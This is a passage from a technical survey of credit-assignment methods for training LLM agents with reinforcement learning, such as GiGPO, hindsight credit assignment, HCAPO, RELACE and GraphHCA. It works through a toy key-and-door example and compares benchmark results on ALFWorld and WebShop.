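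### Runs that pass through the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, get comparisons from rollouts that the trainer already has. Several attempts at one task often reach the same web page or room, and a struggling agent may return to it repeatedly. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the visits to a state and compares what followed:

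Aˢ(a) = (return after this visit − mean return over all visits) / F

F is either the standard deviation of those returns or 1. The method adds this step-level score to the usual score for the whole trajectory. During training on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, more than 65% of states occurred more than once.

With F = 1 and no discounting, the four rollouts from the first section give these step-level scores:

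| Shared state | Returns | Step-level scores | True advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | take key: 1, 1; leave key: 0, 1 | take key: +0.25, +0.25; leave key: −0.75, +0.25 | +0.4; −0.4 |
| Corridor, with key | left: 1; right: 1 | left: 0; right: 0 | 0; 0 |
| Corridor, without key | left: 0; right: 1 | left: −0.5; right: +0.5 | 0; 0 |

All four rollouts share the start, so the comparison there is the same one GRPO makes between whole trajectories, and the lucky run still gets +0.25 for leaving the key behind. Both agents with the key succeeded, so their choice of corridor correctly gets 0. But without the key, the right corridor gets +0.5 and the left −0.5, because one of the two agents happened to get through the door.

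GiGPO normally discounts returns, so actions in the same successful run can have different returns. Feng and colleagues give an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, in which the agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. Both clicks come before the same success, but the right click is closer to it and so has the higher discounted return.

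It is hard to decide which states count as the same. If the agent's view of the corridor did not show whether it had the key, all four rollouts would form one group, and the scores for left and right would partly reflect the earlier decision about the key. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) raises this objection to grouping by repeated states, since the agent may have made different amounts of progress on the task before each visit. States may also hardly ever repeat exactly. *STAPO* (2026) groups free-text observations that are sufficiently similar, which finds more matches but risks more false ones.

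GiGPO did worse than GRPO in the search experiments by Tao and colleagues, even though it falls back to GRPO when no states repeat. Over four benchmarks, it averaged 26.5% against GRPO's 29.5% with the smaller model, and 29.7% against 32.5% with the larger one. Its success on household and shopping tasks may depend on how often agents there return to the same state.

### The lucky-action error

The scores of −0.5 and +0.5 for the two corridors are an example of a *lucky-action error*, in which an action gets credit for good luck that came after it. This error is most likely for actions the agent rarely tries. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a state in ALFWorld that eight rollouts passed through. Seven took action A, and six of them succeeded. The other took action B and succeeded. If F is the standard deviation and there is no discounting, GiGPO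 gives +0.38 to each success and −2.65 to the failure. The scores for the seven runs of A then add up to −0.38, while the single run of B gets +0.38. Training would therefore shift probability from A, which worked six times out of seven, to B, which the agent had tried only once.

Such lopsided groups become more common as the agent improves and comes to favour certain actions. In one training run, the share of states where the agent had repeated at least one action, but might have tried others only once, rose from 9% to 28%. Li, Zhou and colleagues call the resulting error a bias, but it is closer to noise. An action tried only once gets too much credit if it succeeds and too little if it fails, and these errors largely cancel over many groups. They can still make training unstable in the meantime.

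Their remedy, ECPO, starts by averaging the returns of all runs that took the same action. It then pulls each average towards the mean μ of the whole group, with more force if there are few runs:

adjusted average = (n × average return of the action + κμ) / (n + κ)

With κ = 2, the adjustment lowers B's average from 1 to 0.917 and raises A's from 0.857 to 0.861. The method then subtracts μ, which is 0.875 here, from each adjusted average and divides by their standard deviation. The division defeats the purpose of the adjustment, because the two averages are now so close together that their standard deviation is small, and B gets a score of +1.34.

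What rescues the example is a second component, a weight that depends on how well the choice of action explains the returns:

weight = tanh(n / 2) × between-action variance / (between-action variance + within-action variance)

In this formula, n is the number of visits to the state. Nearly all the variation in the example is among the runs of A, so the weight is only 0.02, and B's final score is about +0.03. In ablations on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each component alone raised the success rate from 87.5% to almost 90%, and both together raised it to 92.7%. The effect varied by task, and success on tasks that involve placing two objects fell from 91.7% to 81.7%.

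For the two agents without the key, these formulas give −0.76 and +0.76, compared with −1 and +1 for GiGPO with the same kind of scaling. Each corridor has only one run, so the variance within each action comes out as zero, and the method treats the difference between the corridors as reliable. (The training runs also applied a depth threshold and a minimum weight in certain states, which these calculations leave out.)

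Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, derive a weight from an explicit goal. Let Aˢ be GiGPO's step-level score with F = 1, and A\* the true advantage. They look for the number w that makes wAˢ as close as possible to A\*, in the sense of minimizing the average of (wAˢ − A\*)². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = E[Aˢ A\*] / E[(Aˢ)²]

This contains the unknown A\*, but if the N runs through a state are independent, both averages simplify. A run's own return is part of the mean that the method subtracts from it, so on average Aˢ is only (N − 1)/N of the true advantage. The numerator is therefore (N − 1)/N times the variance of Q across actions. The denominator is (N − 1)/N times the total variance of the returns, and the common factor cancels:

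w = variance of Q across actions / total variance of returns

So w is the fraction of the variation due to the choice of action. For the key decision, the variance of Q is 0.16 and the total variance is 0.25, so w is 0.64. For the corridors, w is 0, which would remove the error. But estimating w requires at least two runs of each action, and the group of four has only one per corridor. With too few runs, AdaStep keeps the full step-level score, so the −0.5 and +0.5 remain. No formula could correct these scores from two runs alone, because the same results would occur if the right corridor really were better.

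Keeping the unreliable scores worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues reached 97.6% on ALFWorld and 82.4% on WebShop when they kept the scores, compared with 92.2% and 80.1% when they discarded them. A noisy comparison evidently still contains some information, at least on these tasks.

The weight does help when there are enough runs. In one group on ALFWorld, four rollouts washed a pot although the task was to cool it, and one of the four later succeeded anyway. GiGPO scored the washing at +4.13 in that run and −0.74 in each of the others, for an average of +0.48. AdaStep scored it at +0.86 in the successful run and −0.56 in each of the others, for an average of −0.21. Luck can also affect the length of a run. Two agents on WebShop correctly selected the same flavour of meat snack, but one finished in 8 steps while the other wandered around and took 23. Because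 of discounting, GiGPO scored this choice at +3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one. AdaStep scored it at +1.07 and +0.35.

### Branching on purpose

If a state has too few runs for a fair comparison, the trainer can create more. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TriGRPO, that does this. When a rollout reaches a state that an earlier successful attempt also visited, and is about to take a different action, TriGRPO starts a second branch with the action from the successful attempt. The agent then continues the branch by itself.

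They prove that such a substitution helps on average, or at least does no harm, if the states match exactly and the substitute comes from the distribution of actions in successful runs, which is also used to calculate the hindsight ratio. The expected gain in the chance of success is the variance of Q across actions divided by the value of the state. This is 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.32 for the key decision and zero in the corridor. A direct calculation for the key gives the same gain, since nine out of ten successful agents took it, and copying their choices raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

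The step-level signal is the difference between the rewards of the two branches. Luck can still affect this difference in a single pair. If the trainer branched at the corridor, one branch would succeed and the other fail in 18% of pairs, even though the corridors are equivalent. TriGRPO applies the difference to the decisions the agent makes on the new branch after the substituted action. The model learns the substituted action itself by imitation rather than from this difference.

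*FACT* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes more careful comparisons for agents that edit videos. It saves the whole editing project, including the timeline and source references. It then runs the restored-state comparison from the previous section, with several alternative actions and repeated branches, and scores the finished videos.

Branching at every step would take too much compute, so Yan and colleagues use the branches to train a critic, which then scores actions in ordinary rollouts. The critic predicts the result of an action before the tool runs, then values the actual result. The difference in value between the predicted and actual results is luck in Pan and Schölkopf's sense, such as when an export fails through no fault of the agent. Only the advantage goes into the policy update. The system also tests the critic on unseen branches and scales down the credit by multiplying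 it by signal / (signal + error), much like AdaStep's weight.

### Gains and computing costs

The table compares each method with a simpler baseline that the same researchers used. The scores are success rates in per cent, except for FACT's, which are quality ratings on a five-point scale. The agents for ALFWorld and WebShop use Alibaba's open Qwen models.

| Method | Source | Tasks | Result by model size | Extra computation |
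|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO, against PPO | Kazemnejad and colleagues | MATH and GSM8K (school mathematics) | same peak accuracy in 1/3 of the time (1.1B) or 2/3 (7B) | iterations up to 5 times (1.1B) or twice (7B) as long |
| GiGPO, against GRPO | Feng and colleagues | ALFWorld | 72.8 → 86.1 (1.5B); 77.6 → 90.2 (7B) | about 0.15% of iteration time |
| | | WebShop | 56.8 → 67.4 (1.5B); 66.1 → 75.2 (7B) | |
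| ECPO, against GiGPO | Li, Zhou and colleagues | ALFWorld | 87.5 → 92.7 (1.5B); 90.8 → 91.9 (7B) | 0.1% for computing advantages |
| | | WebShop | 64.6 → 71.9 (1.5B); 72.4 → 74.7 (7B) | |
| AdaStep, against GiGPO | Wang and colleagues | ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | gains of 0.5 to 9.4 points (1.7B, 4B and 7B) | 1% more time for computing credit |
| TriGRPO, against GiGPO | Zhao and colleagues | ALFWorld | 86.7 → 88.3 (1.5B); 87.6 → 93.8 (3B); 90.8 → 93.8 (7B) | 11% fewer tokens (1.5B), 6% fewer (3B), 20% more (7B) |
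| TRACE, against GRPO | Tao and colleagues | average of four search benchmarks | 29.5 → 34.0 (4B); 32.5 → 38.1 (30B) | a frozen model scores the answer at each step |
| FACT, against the best other method | Yan and colleagues | video editing | 1.926 → 1.975 (2B); 2.114 → 2.119 (4B); 2.129 → 2.210 (9B) | repeated branches run to completion |

GiGPO's extra 0.54 seconds make up 0.15% of an iteration of about 363 seconds. Feng and colleagues report "< 0.002%", apparently because they did not convert the fraction to a percentage. VinePPO is the only method in the table that makes each iteration several times longer, but it saves time overall because it needs far fewer iterations, about a ninth as many for the smaller model.

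GiGPO's gains over GRPO are large compared with the variation between its three training runs, which have a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points. The refinements of GiGPO are harder to judge, especially for larger models. GiGPO's own success rate on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model ranges from 72.4% to 77.6% across three of these papers, depending on the set-up and the choice of F. ECPO's 74.7% is higher than the GiGPO result in the ECPO paper, but slightly below the 75.2% that Feng and colleagues achieved for GiGPO with F = 1.

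The TriGRPO comparison has other weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues report the peak score during training, which favours runs that fluctuate. They also test on only 128 tasks, so the smallest model's 1.6-point gain is about two tasks. At 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, their success rates for GRPO and GiGPO match those published by Feng and colleagues to the decimal, so these figures may come from the earlier experiments rather than new runs. The 3-billion-parameter comparison, where TriGRPO gains 6.2 points, doesn't have this problem.

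FACT's advantage is small at every model size and practically zero for the 4-billion-parameter model. More notably, FACT improved the smallest model's videos, while GRPO and most of the other methods made them worse than before training. GRPO's score fell from 1.845 to 1.748.

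## Hindsight: changing the goal and reweighting the actions

Two methods with similar names use the outcome of a finished run differently. *Hindsight experience replay* changes the goal, so that a failed run becomes a successful attempt at whatever it did achieve. *Hindsight credit assignment* keeps the goal and compares how probable each action was before and after taking the outcome into account. Hindsight experience replay produces successes for an agent that has none, but it doesn't assign different credit to different steps of a run. Hindsight credit assignment does, but it needs some successful runs.

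### Replaying a failure under another goal

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. An ordinary learner gets no reward and learns almost nothing. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is an example of how to hit that spot.

To use such examples, the policy must take a goal as input along with the state. After each episode, the method stores every step with the original goal and then again with one or more goals that the episode reached, recalculating the reward for each goal. The learner trains on random samples from this store, so it must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by a different policy or for a different goal. GRPO doesn't qualify as it stands, because it learns from fresh rollouts of the current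 policy on the task in the prompt.

In a toy problem used to test hindsight replay, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 at every step until the string matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that explores at random will almost never reach the target. A standard value-learning method solved the problem only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it easily solved the problem with 50 bits.

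The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. Without replay, the learner failed at all three tasks, and with replay it solved all three almost perfectly. Replay worked best with four or eight extra goals per stored step, chosen from states that the same episode reached later. Goals from other episodes worked worst. The learner needed some help with the pick-and-place task, so half the training episodes began from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two trials out of five, and in all five after retraining with noise added to the observations.

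The method needs a rule that turns any state into a goal which that state satisfies. This is easy for the robot, because a goal is a position for the box and every state includes the box's position. It is harder for a coding agent, because a half-finished patch that breaks the build leaves the repository in a state nobody would ask for.

### What a lucky run teaches

Andrychowicz and colleagues justify replaying a run under any goal on the grounds that the goal influences the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. This justification holds if the trainer picks the new goal without looking at the result. Hindsight replay, however, picks the goal because the run reached it, so if luck affected the result, the training data contains too many lucky runs.

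Suppose ten agents in the key-and-door task try the door without the key, and one gets through. With four extra copies of each step, the successful attempt appears five times under the goal "open the door", each time as a success. The nine failures appear under that goal once each, because their extra copies have the goal "leave the door shut". The learner trains on 5 successes in 14 attempts and estimates the chance of success at 0.36 instead of 0.1. By the same calculation, its estimate with the key is 0.98 instead of 0.9.

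Taking the key still looks better, so in this task the error slows learning without reversing the agent's preference, but it could reverse other decisions. If the agent at the door also had a slow but certain way in, worth 0.3 after discounting, it should choose that route, but it would prefer the gamble because the gamble appears to be worth 0.36. The problem hardly arises in simulated physics, where the same push nearly always moves the box the same distance.

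The bias takes another form if the agent imitates runs that reached the goal. It then learns from the lucky run, in which the key was left behind, as much as from any other success. In the group of four rollouts from the first section, the lucky run is one of the three successes. Over many runs, lucky runs would make up one in ten successes, so the agent would learn to take the key with probability 0.9.

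### Relabelling the failures of language agents

Language agents can describe goals in words, so more of their failed runs can be reused. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must find a supplier below a certain price. It compares seven suppliers, and the best one is just over the limit. The agent has failed the task, but the run is still a good demonstration of how to compare suppliers.

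AgentHER rewrites the request and leaves the run unchanged. It sorts failed runs by type of failure and discards those with serious reasoning errors, such as invented observations. It also lists what the agent achieved, using only facts from the agent's observations. A language model then writes a request that the run would have satisfied, and a second model from a different developer checks it. The first model has up to three attempts to pass this check, though a fallback admits some requests that the second model never approved. Finally, AgentHER fine-tunes the agent's model to imitate the relabelled runs and the original successes.

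Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, and tested on 200 different tasks. Relabelling the failures cost $2.98, and adding them to the training data raised success rates by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points over training on the successes alone. Training on the same failures with their original requests did 12 to 13 points worse, so the benefit came from the new labels rather than the extra data.

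Human raters judged 97.1% of the new WebArena labels to be correct, meaning that the run did what the new request asks for. A run that succeeded by luck also passes that test. Running the agent again on the new request could expose such luck. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) re-runs relabelled tasks to build a store of written advice for agents, and notes that the second run may differ from the first. It treats the differences as useful new material, but they could equally be used to check whether the first run was lucky.

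Relabelling can also happen during reinforcement learning. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to robots controlled by vision-language-action models. When the policy can't yet do a task, the method relabels its failed attempts with the tasks they did accomplish and trains on the relabelled attempts, so that the progress carries over to the original task.

None of this assigns credit within a run. If the shopping agent opened two irrelevant pages while comparing its seven suppliers, imitation reinforces those clicks too.

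### The hindsight ratio

An agent that imitates successful runs learns how probable each action is given success. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) compares the same kind of probability with the policy to see which actions were relevant to the outcome, but the agent never uses it to choose actions.

Let h(a | s, y) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that outcome y followed. Bayes' rule gives

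h(a | s, y) = π(a | s) × P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

and dividing by the policy gives the *hindsight ratio*:

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

The right-hand side is the factor by which the action changes the probability of the outcome. It is above 1 if the action makes the outcome more likely, below 1 if the action makes it less likely, and 1 if the action is irrelevant.

In the key-and-door task, the agent takes the key half the time, and half of all runs succeed. It took the key in nine out of ten successful runs, so the ratio for taking it is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the ratio for leaving it is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The agent used the left and right corridors equally often in successful runs, so both corridors have a ratio of 1.

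The ratio turns an average over all runs into the value of one particular action. If the only reward R comes at the end, and there is no discounting,

Q(s, a) = average over all runs from s of (hindsight ratio of a × R)

This correctly gives 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 for taking the key and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for leaving it. Subtracting 1 from the ratio before multiplying gives the advantage, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.4 for taking the key and 0 for either corridor.

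The average for an action includes runs in which the agent chose a different action. Every success therefore raises the estimate for taking the key, even a lucky success in which the agent left it behind. Three of the four rollouts succeeded, so the estimated advantages are 0.75 × 0.8 = +0.6 for taking the key and −0.6 for leaving it. Both are too large in magnitude, because this policy would average fewer than three successes in four, but the corridors get exactly 0. With exact ratios, even fifty forks in the corridor would add no noise.

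If the trainer wants to update only the action the agent took, the formula has to change, because runs with the key already succeed more often. Harutyunyan and colleagues derive a version for this case that turns the ratio upside down:

A(s, a) = average over runs that took a of (1 − π/h) × R

A success with the key then scores 1 − 0.5/0.9 = +0.44, and a success without it scores 1 − 0.5/0.1 = −4. Runs with the key succeed 90% of the time and runs without it 10% of the time, so their average scores are +0.4 and −0.4. Multiplying the reward by the original ratio would count the effect of the key twice and give 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, which is impossible for a probability of success.

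The hindsight probabilities are unknown, so Harutyunyan and colleagues train a network to predict the action from the state and the outcome. They argue that this is often easier than predicting the future, because an action can lead to many futures, but few actions explain a given future. They tested the method on three small problems, averaging 100 runs on each. In one, every state in a chain offers a shortcut to the goal. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, ordinary estimates of the shortcut's advantage were poor, but the hindsight estimates stayed accurate because they also learned from runs along the longer path. They left larger problems to future work. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists two obstacles to using the method on such problems: learning the hindsight probabilities from limited data and combining them with a value baseline.

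### When the outcome gives the action away

So far the outcome y has been success, but in the main version of the method y is the future state in which the reward arrives. That state can contain a record of how the agent got there. Suppose the agent leaves muddy footprints, so that the final state shows an open door and a trail from the left corridor. Given that state, the agent certainly went left, so the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2 for the left corridor and 0 for the right. Going left now gets twice the credit it should and going right gets none, even though the choice of corridor is irrelevant.

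The estimate is still correct on average, since half the successful agents came from the right, but it no longer has an advantage over simpler methods. If the final state completely reveals which action was taken, the ratio is 1/π(a | s) for that action and 0 for all the others. The update then becomes R × ∇ log π(a | s), which is the ordinary policy gradient and just as noisy.

This is the main objection to hindsight credit assignment, and it led Meulemans and colleagues to develop a successor in 2023 called COCOA, short for counterfactual contribution analysis. As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains, COCOA measures an action's contribution to the rewarding event rather than to the rewarding state, which reduces the spurious credit. Li and colleagues give its weight as

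P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

where u is usually just the reward. The footprints don't affect the reward, so both corridors get 0 again, while taking the key gets +0.8 and leaving it −0.8. Harutyunyan and colleagues had also proposed conditioning on the return instead of the state, which comes to the same thing when a single reward of 1 or 0 arrives at the end. It did no better than an ordinary policy gradient on a problem with random rewards along the way, because the network then had to model the randomness.

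The objection is especially serious for language agents because their state is often the whole transcript, which by the end of a run contains every action. Conditioning on it would make every ratio 1/π. A trainer therefore has to decide how much of the outcome to condition on. The single word "success" is safe, but a full final page may show which buttons the agent pressed.

### HCAPO: putting the outcome in the prompt

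*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCAPO, a method that uses the agent's own model instead of training a separate network. HCAPO puts the outcome in the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took. This step only processes existing text, and it took 8.3% of training time.

The score of an action with n tokens is

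exp[ (1 / 5n) × Σ log-probability of each token, given the outcome ]

Dividing by n keeps long actions from scoring low just because they are long. The 5 is a temperature that brings the scores closer together. For example, an average token probability of 0.5 becomes a score of 0.87, and 0.9 becomes 0.98.

HCAPO then divides each step's score by the mean score for the run and clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. It multiplies the clipped ratio by the discounted return, standardizes the product across the group, and adds the result to the GRPO score. If the added term is negative in a successful run, HCAPO sets it to zero.

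The division is the weak point. In the theory, the denominator is the probability of the same action in the same state without knowledge of the outcome, which equals the hindsight probability averaged over all possible outcomes. Tan and colleagues cite this equality to justify their denominator, but they average over different actions in different states, all with the same outcome. Their average doesn't include the probability that the agent originally gave to the action, so it can't show whether the outcome changed that probability.

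The table applies HCAPO's formula to the key-and-door task, assuming every action is one token and the model's hindsight probabilities given success are exact.

| Successful run | Step | Hindsight probability | Ratio in the theory | Ratio in HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | take the key | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.03 |
| | choose a corridor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| | try the door | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Without the key | leave the key | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
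| | choose a corridor | 0.5 | 1 | 1.04 |
| | try the door | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |

HCAPO's ratio is highest for trying the door, the most predictable step because the agent has no alternative. The corridor scores below average in the run with the key because it was a coin flip. The ratio measures something closer to how obvious an action looks in hindsight than to how much it helped. It still ranks leaving the key lowest in the lucky run, because a mistake also tends to look improbable given success.

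These ratios make little difference to the update. If we standardize across the group of four at each position, HCAPO gives leaving the key a total score of +0.78 in the lucky run, compared with +1.32 for taking it in the other successes. GRPO gave both +0.58. Summed over the group, taking the key scores +2.64 and the right corridor +2.40, so the corridor still looks almost as important as the key. HCAPO also multiplies the return by the ratio for the action taken, which double-counts the action's effect, but the clipping keeps this error small.

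Zhang also objects that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself separate luck from causal contribution. HCAPO's scores depend on the model's assumptions about the task. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may score actions poorly and that a prompt containing the outcome differs from the model's usual input. They also found that in household tasks the model identified the decisive action, such as cleaning an object, but sometimes gave low scores to the necessary steps before it, such as walking to the right place. An optional smoothing step therefore averages each action's credit with the next action's credit.

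Even so, with a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1% for GRPO, and on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6%. Smoothing raised HCAPO's ALFWorld success rate to 96.9%. On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, increasing the weight of the hindsight term from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1 raised success from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0%.

These results don't establish that the ratio is responsible. The hindsight term also contains a discount of 0.95 per step, which GRPO lacks, so changing the term's weight changes the influence of both the ratio and the discount. The discount reduces the return credited to the first action to 70% in an eight-step run and to 8% in a fifty-step run, while the clipped ratio can vary the credit only by a factor of 1.5. Discounting also favours short runs, which may be why HCAPO's agents needed about 5.8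 steps on WebShop and GRPO's about 7.8, though Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to the ratio. Running HCAPO with every ratio set to 1 would show whether the ratio is responsible.

HCAPO performs about as well as GiGPO, which compares actions in repeated states. Tan and colleagues took GiGPO's results from Feng and colleagues. HCAPO scores 0.6 points higher on ALFWorld and 1.0 higher on WebShop, well within the variation between training runs. On seven sets of search questions, they report averages of 48.3% for HCAPO and 47.2% for GiGPO with the larger model, but HCAPO's seven individual scores average 47.3%, nearly the same as GiGPO's average.

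### RELACE: scoring each action twice

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) restores the missing denominator. The model scores each action twice, first with the original prompt and then with a prompt that contains the outcome, and the method divides the second score by the first. An action that was obvious from the original prompt gets a high score both times, so its ratio stays near 1. With exact probabilities, this division would recover the 1.8 for taking the key and the 1 for either corridor.

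RELACE still divides the ratios by their mean over the run and clips them to between 0.8 and 1.2, which distorts them. In a successful run with the key, the ratios 1.8, 1 and 1 become 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The distortion matters less than in HCAPO because RELACE then compares actions only with others taken in nearly identical states, as GiGPO does. Two agents that carried the key down different corridors both get 0.8, so the difference between them is zero. Among agents without the key, one corridor can still score higher than the other by chance.

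The outcome prompt combines the two kinds of hindsight. It relabels the goal by replacing the original task with an instruction to reach the exact final page or observation of the run. The model therefore gives the probability that an agent trying to reach that state would take the action, not the probability that an agent that reached it took the action. For example, an agent that wants the door open would always take the key, but one in ten agents that got it open did not. A detailed final observation also makes the footprint problem more likely.

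In the training records, the new prompt appears to do more than add information. When actions are drawn from the policy, the hindsight ratio in any state should average 1, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Over the first 50 training steps on WebShop, the average score was 0.92 with the original prompt and 0.28 with the outcome prompt. These scores are length-adjusted, so their ratio needn't average exactly 1, but a gap this large means that the changed instruction made nearly all the agent's actions look improbable. Dividing by the mean over the run removes this general shift, which is a better reason for that step than the one Tan and colleagues give.

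In an ablation on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO reached 73.8%. Weighting its returns by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%, and the full method, which also divides by the original score, gave 79.4%. This last gain of 3.7 points is the most direct evidence that the division helps, but it is only a little larger than the standard deviation of 2.7 points between training runs. The comparison with GiGPO is less controlled, because RELACE used a discount of 0.6 per step and GiGPO used 0.95. Scoring the actions took about 8% of the training time.

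### GraphHCA: success after the step over success before it

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, do without the outcome prompt altogether. Bayes' rule has already turned the hindsight ratio into the probability of success after the action, divided by the probability before it. If the environment is deterministic, the action leads to a single next state s′, and the ratio becomes

V(s′) / V(s)

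This ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for taking the key. For either corridor, it is 1, both with the key (0.9 / 0.9) and without it (0.1 / 0.1).

The methods in the previous section use the difference V(s′) − V(s), while hindsight credit assignment uses the ratio V(s′)/V(s). The advantage equals V(s) × (ratio − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the key. A trainer with accurate values would therefore learn nothing more from hindsight, so in practice the choice between the methods depends on which quantity is easier to estimate.

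GraphHCA estimates the values by merging all the rollouts for a task into one graph. Identical states become a single node, and each connection is weighted by how often the agents took it. The value is 1 at a success and 0 at a failure. Everywhere else it is 0.95 times the weighted average of the next states' values. Zhu and colleagues prove that these equations have exactly one solution, even if the graph contains loops. The credit for a step from state s to state s′ is log V(s′) − log V(s), with values floored at 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. The method standardizes this credit among steps that leave the same state, then adds the GRPO score.

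In the group of four rollouts, both agents with the key got through the door, as did one of the two without it. Leaving out the 0.95, which affects all the runs equally here, the graph gives a value of 1 at the door with the key, 0.5 at the door without it, and 0.75 at the start. Both agents without the key pass through the same node at the door, so the left and right corridors lead to the same value and each get a step-level score of 0, whereas GiGPO gave them −0.5 and +0.5. Leaving the key gets −1 in both runs, including the lucky one, and taking it gets +1. With the GRPO score added, the lucky agent's decision to leave the key gets −0.42, whereas GRPO, GiGPO and HCAPO all gave it a positive score.

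This result depends on merging the runs at the door, which requires the two keyless agents to be in identical states there. If the agent's observation included the footprints, the graph would have two doors, one that opened and one that didn't, and the corridors would get −1 and +1. Standardizing makes such errors worse because it discards the size of a difference. Two actions with values of 0.50 and 0.51 also get −1 and +1 if the agents took them equally often.

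The assumption of a deterministic environment does not hold at the door. In the lucky run, the value jumps from 0.1 to 1, so the assumption would give trying the door a ratio of 10, although the true ratio is 1. This error is harmless when the agent has no alternative, but where the agent has a choice, it would credit an action with the luck that followed it.

An ablation shows that averaging over what happened next works better than using only the best outcome. GraphGPO, an earlier method, scores a step by how much closer it brings the agent to success along the shortest path in the graph. In the group of four, the door opened once without the key, so the agent at the door is equally close to success with or without it, and a shortest-path score would give no credit for taking the key. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average in GraphHCA with the maximum, success on ALFWorld with the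 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%. Building the graph and calculating the credit took less than 0.1% of training time.

### Comparing the results

The table shows success rates in per cent for the three methods, each below the GRPO baseline from the same paper.

| Method | Source | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
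| GRPO | Tan and colleagues | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| HCAPO | Tan and colleagues | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GRPO | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| RELACE | Chakrabarti and Indurthi | 96.4 | 97.7 | 79.4 | 82.3 |
| GRPO | Zhu and colleagues | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GraphHCA | Zhu and colleagues | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

The baselines differ almost as much as the methods. GRPO's success rate on WebShop with the smaller model ranges from 56.8% to 71.4%, and with the larger model two of the three GRPO baselines beat HCAPO's 73.8%. Chakrabarti and Indurthi, like Zhu and colleagues, list HCAPO among the methods they outperform, but both papers compare their own results with the figures Tan and colleagues published. Some of HCAPO's apparent deficit on WebShop may therefore come from a weaker training set-up. With the larger model, all three methods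 beat the GRPO baseline in their own paper by 7.0 to 7.7 points on WebShop.

The evidence for a real improvement is stronger on ALFWorld, where every method beats every GRPO baseline at both model sizes. GraphHCA also leads GraphGPO there, by 4.7 points with the smaller model and 2.8 with the larger. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the agent sees as images, it leads 84.0% to 81.6%. On WebShop the two are tied at 81.3% with the smaller model and 0.4 points apart with the larger.

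## Judging steps with a language model after the episode

A language model can read the finished trajectory and name the steps that helped or hurt, rather than score actions by their probabilities as in HCAPO. This *retroactive feedback* can draw on general knowledge that comparing returns leaves out. For example, it can use the fact that keys open doors to mark the lucky agent's leaving the key behind as a mistake, even though the door opened. It can also identify mistakes in a group of runs that all failed, which provides no learning signal for GRPO.

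The language model's verdict is text, but a policy gradient needs a number for every step. The verdict is also weak evidence by Zhang's ranking, because the model only imagines what a different action would have led to. The methods therefore differ mainly in how they turn verdicts into numbers and in what, if anything, can correct a wrong verdict.

### FAULT: pricing the agent's own mistakes

In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to diagnose its own runs. The agent's model first learns to imitate diagnoses written by a stronger model. During reinforcement learning, it reads each finished run along with the outcome and lists the errors. Each entry must include an error class from a fixed list, a step number and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards any entry whose quotation doesn't appear in that step.

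The method, FAULT, then estimates how much each class of error matters. A logistic regression relates the rate of each error to success, comparing only runs of the same task so that hard tasks don't distort the result. Classes that go with failure get a price wₖ between 0 and 1, and all others get 0. A run's total penalty is

P = λ × Σₖ wₖ × (errors of class k) / (number of steps)

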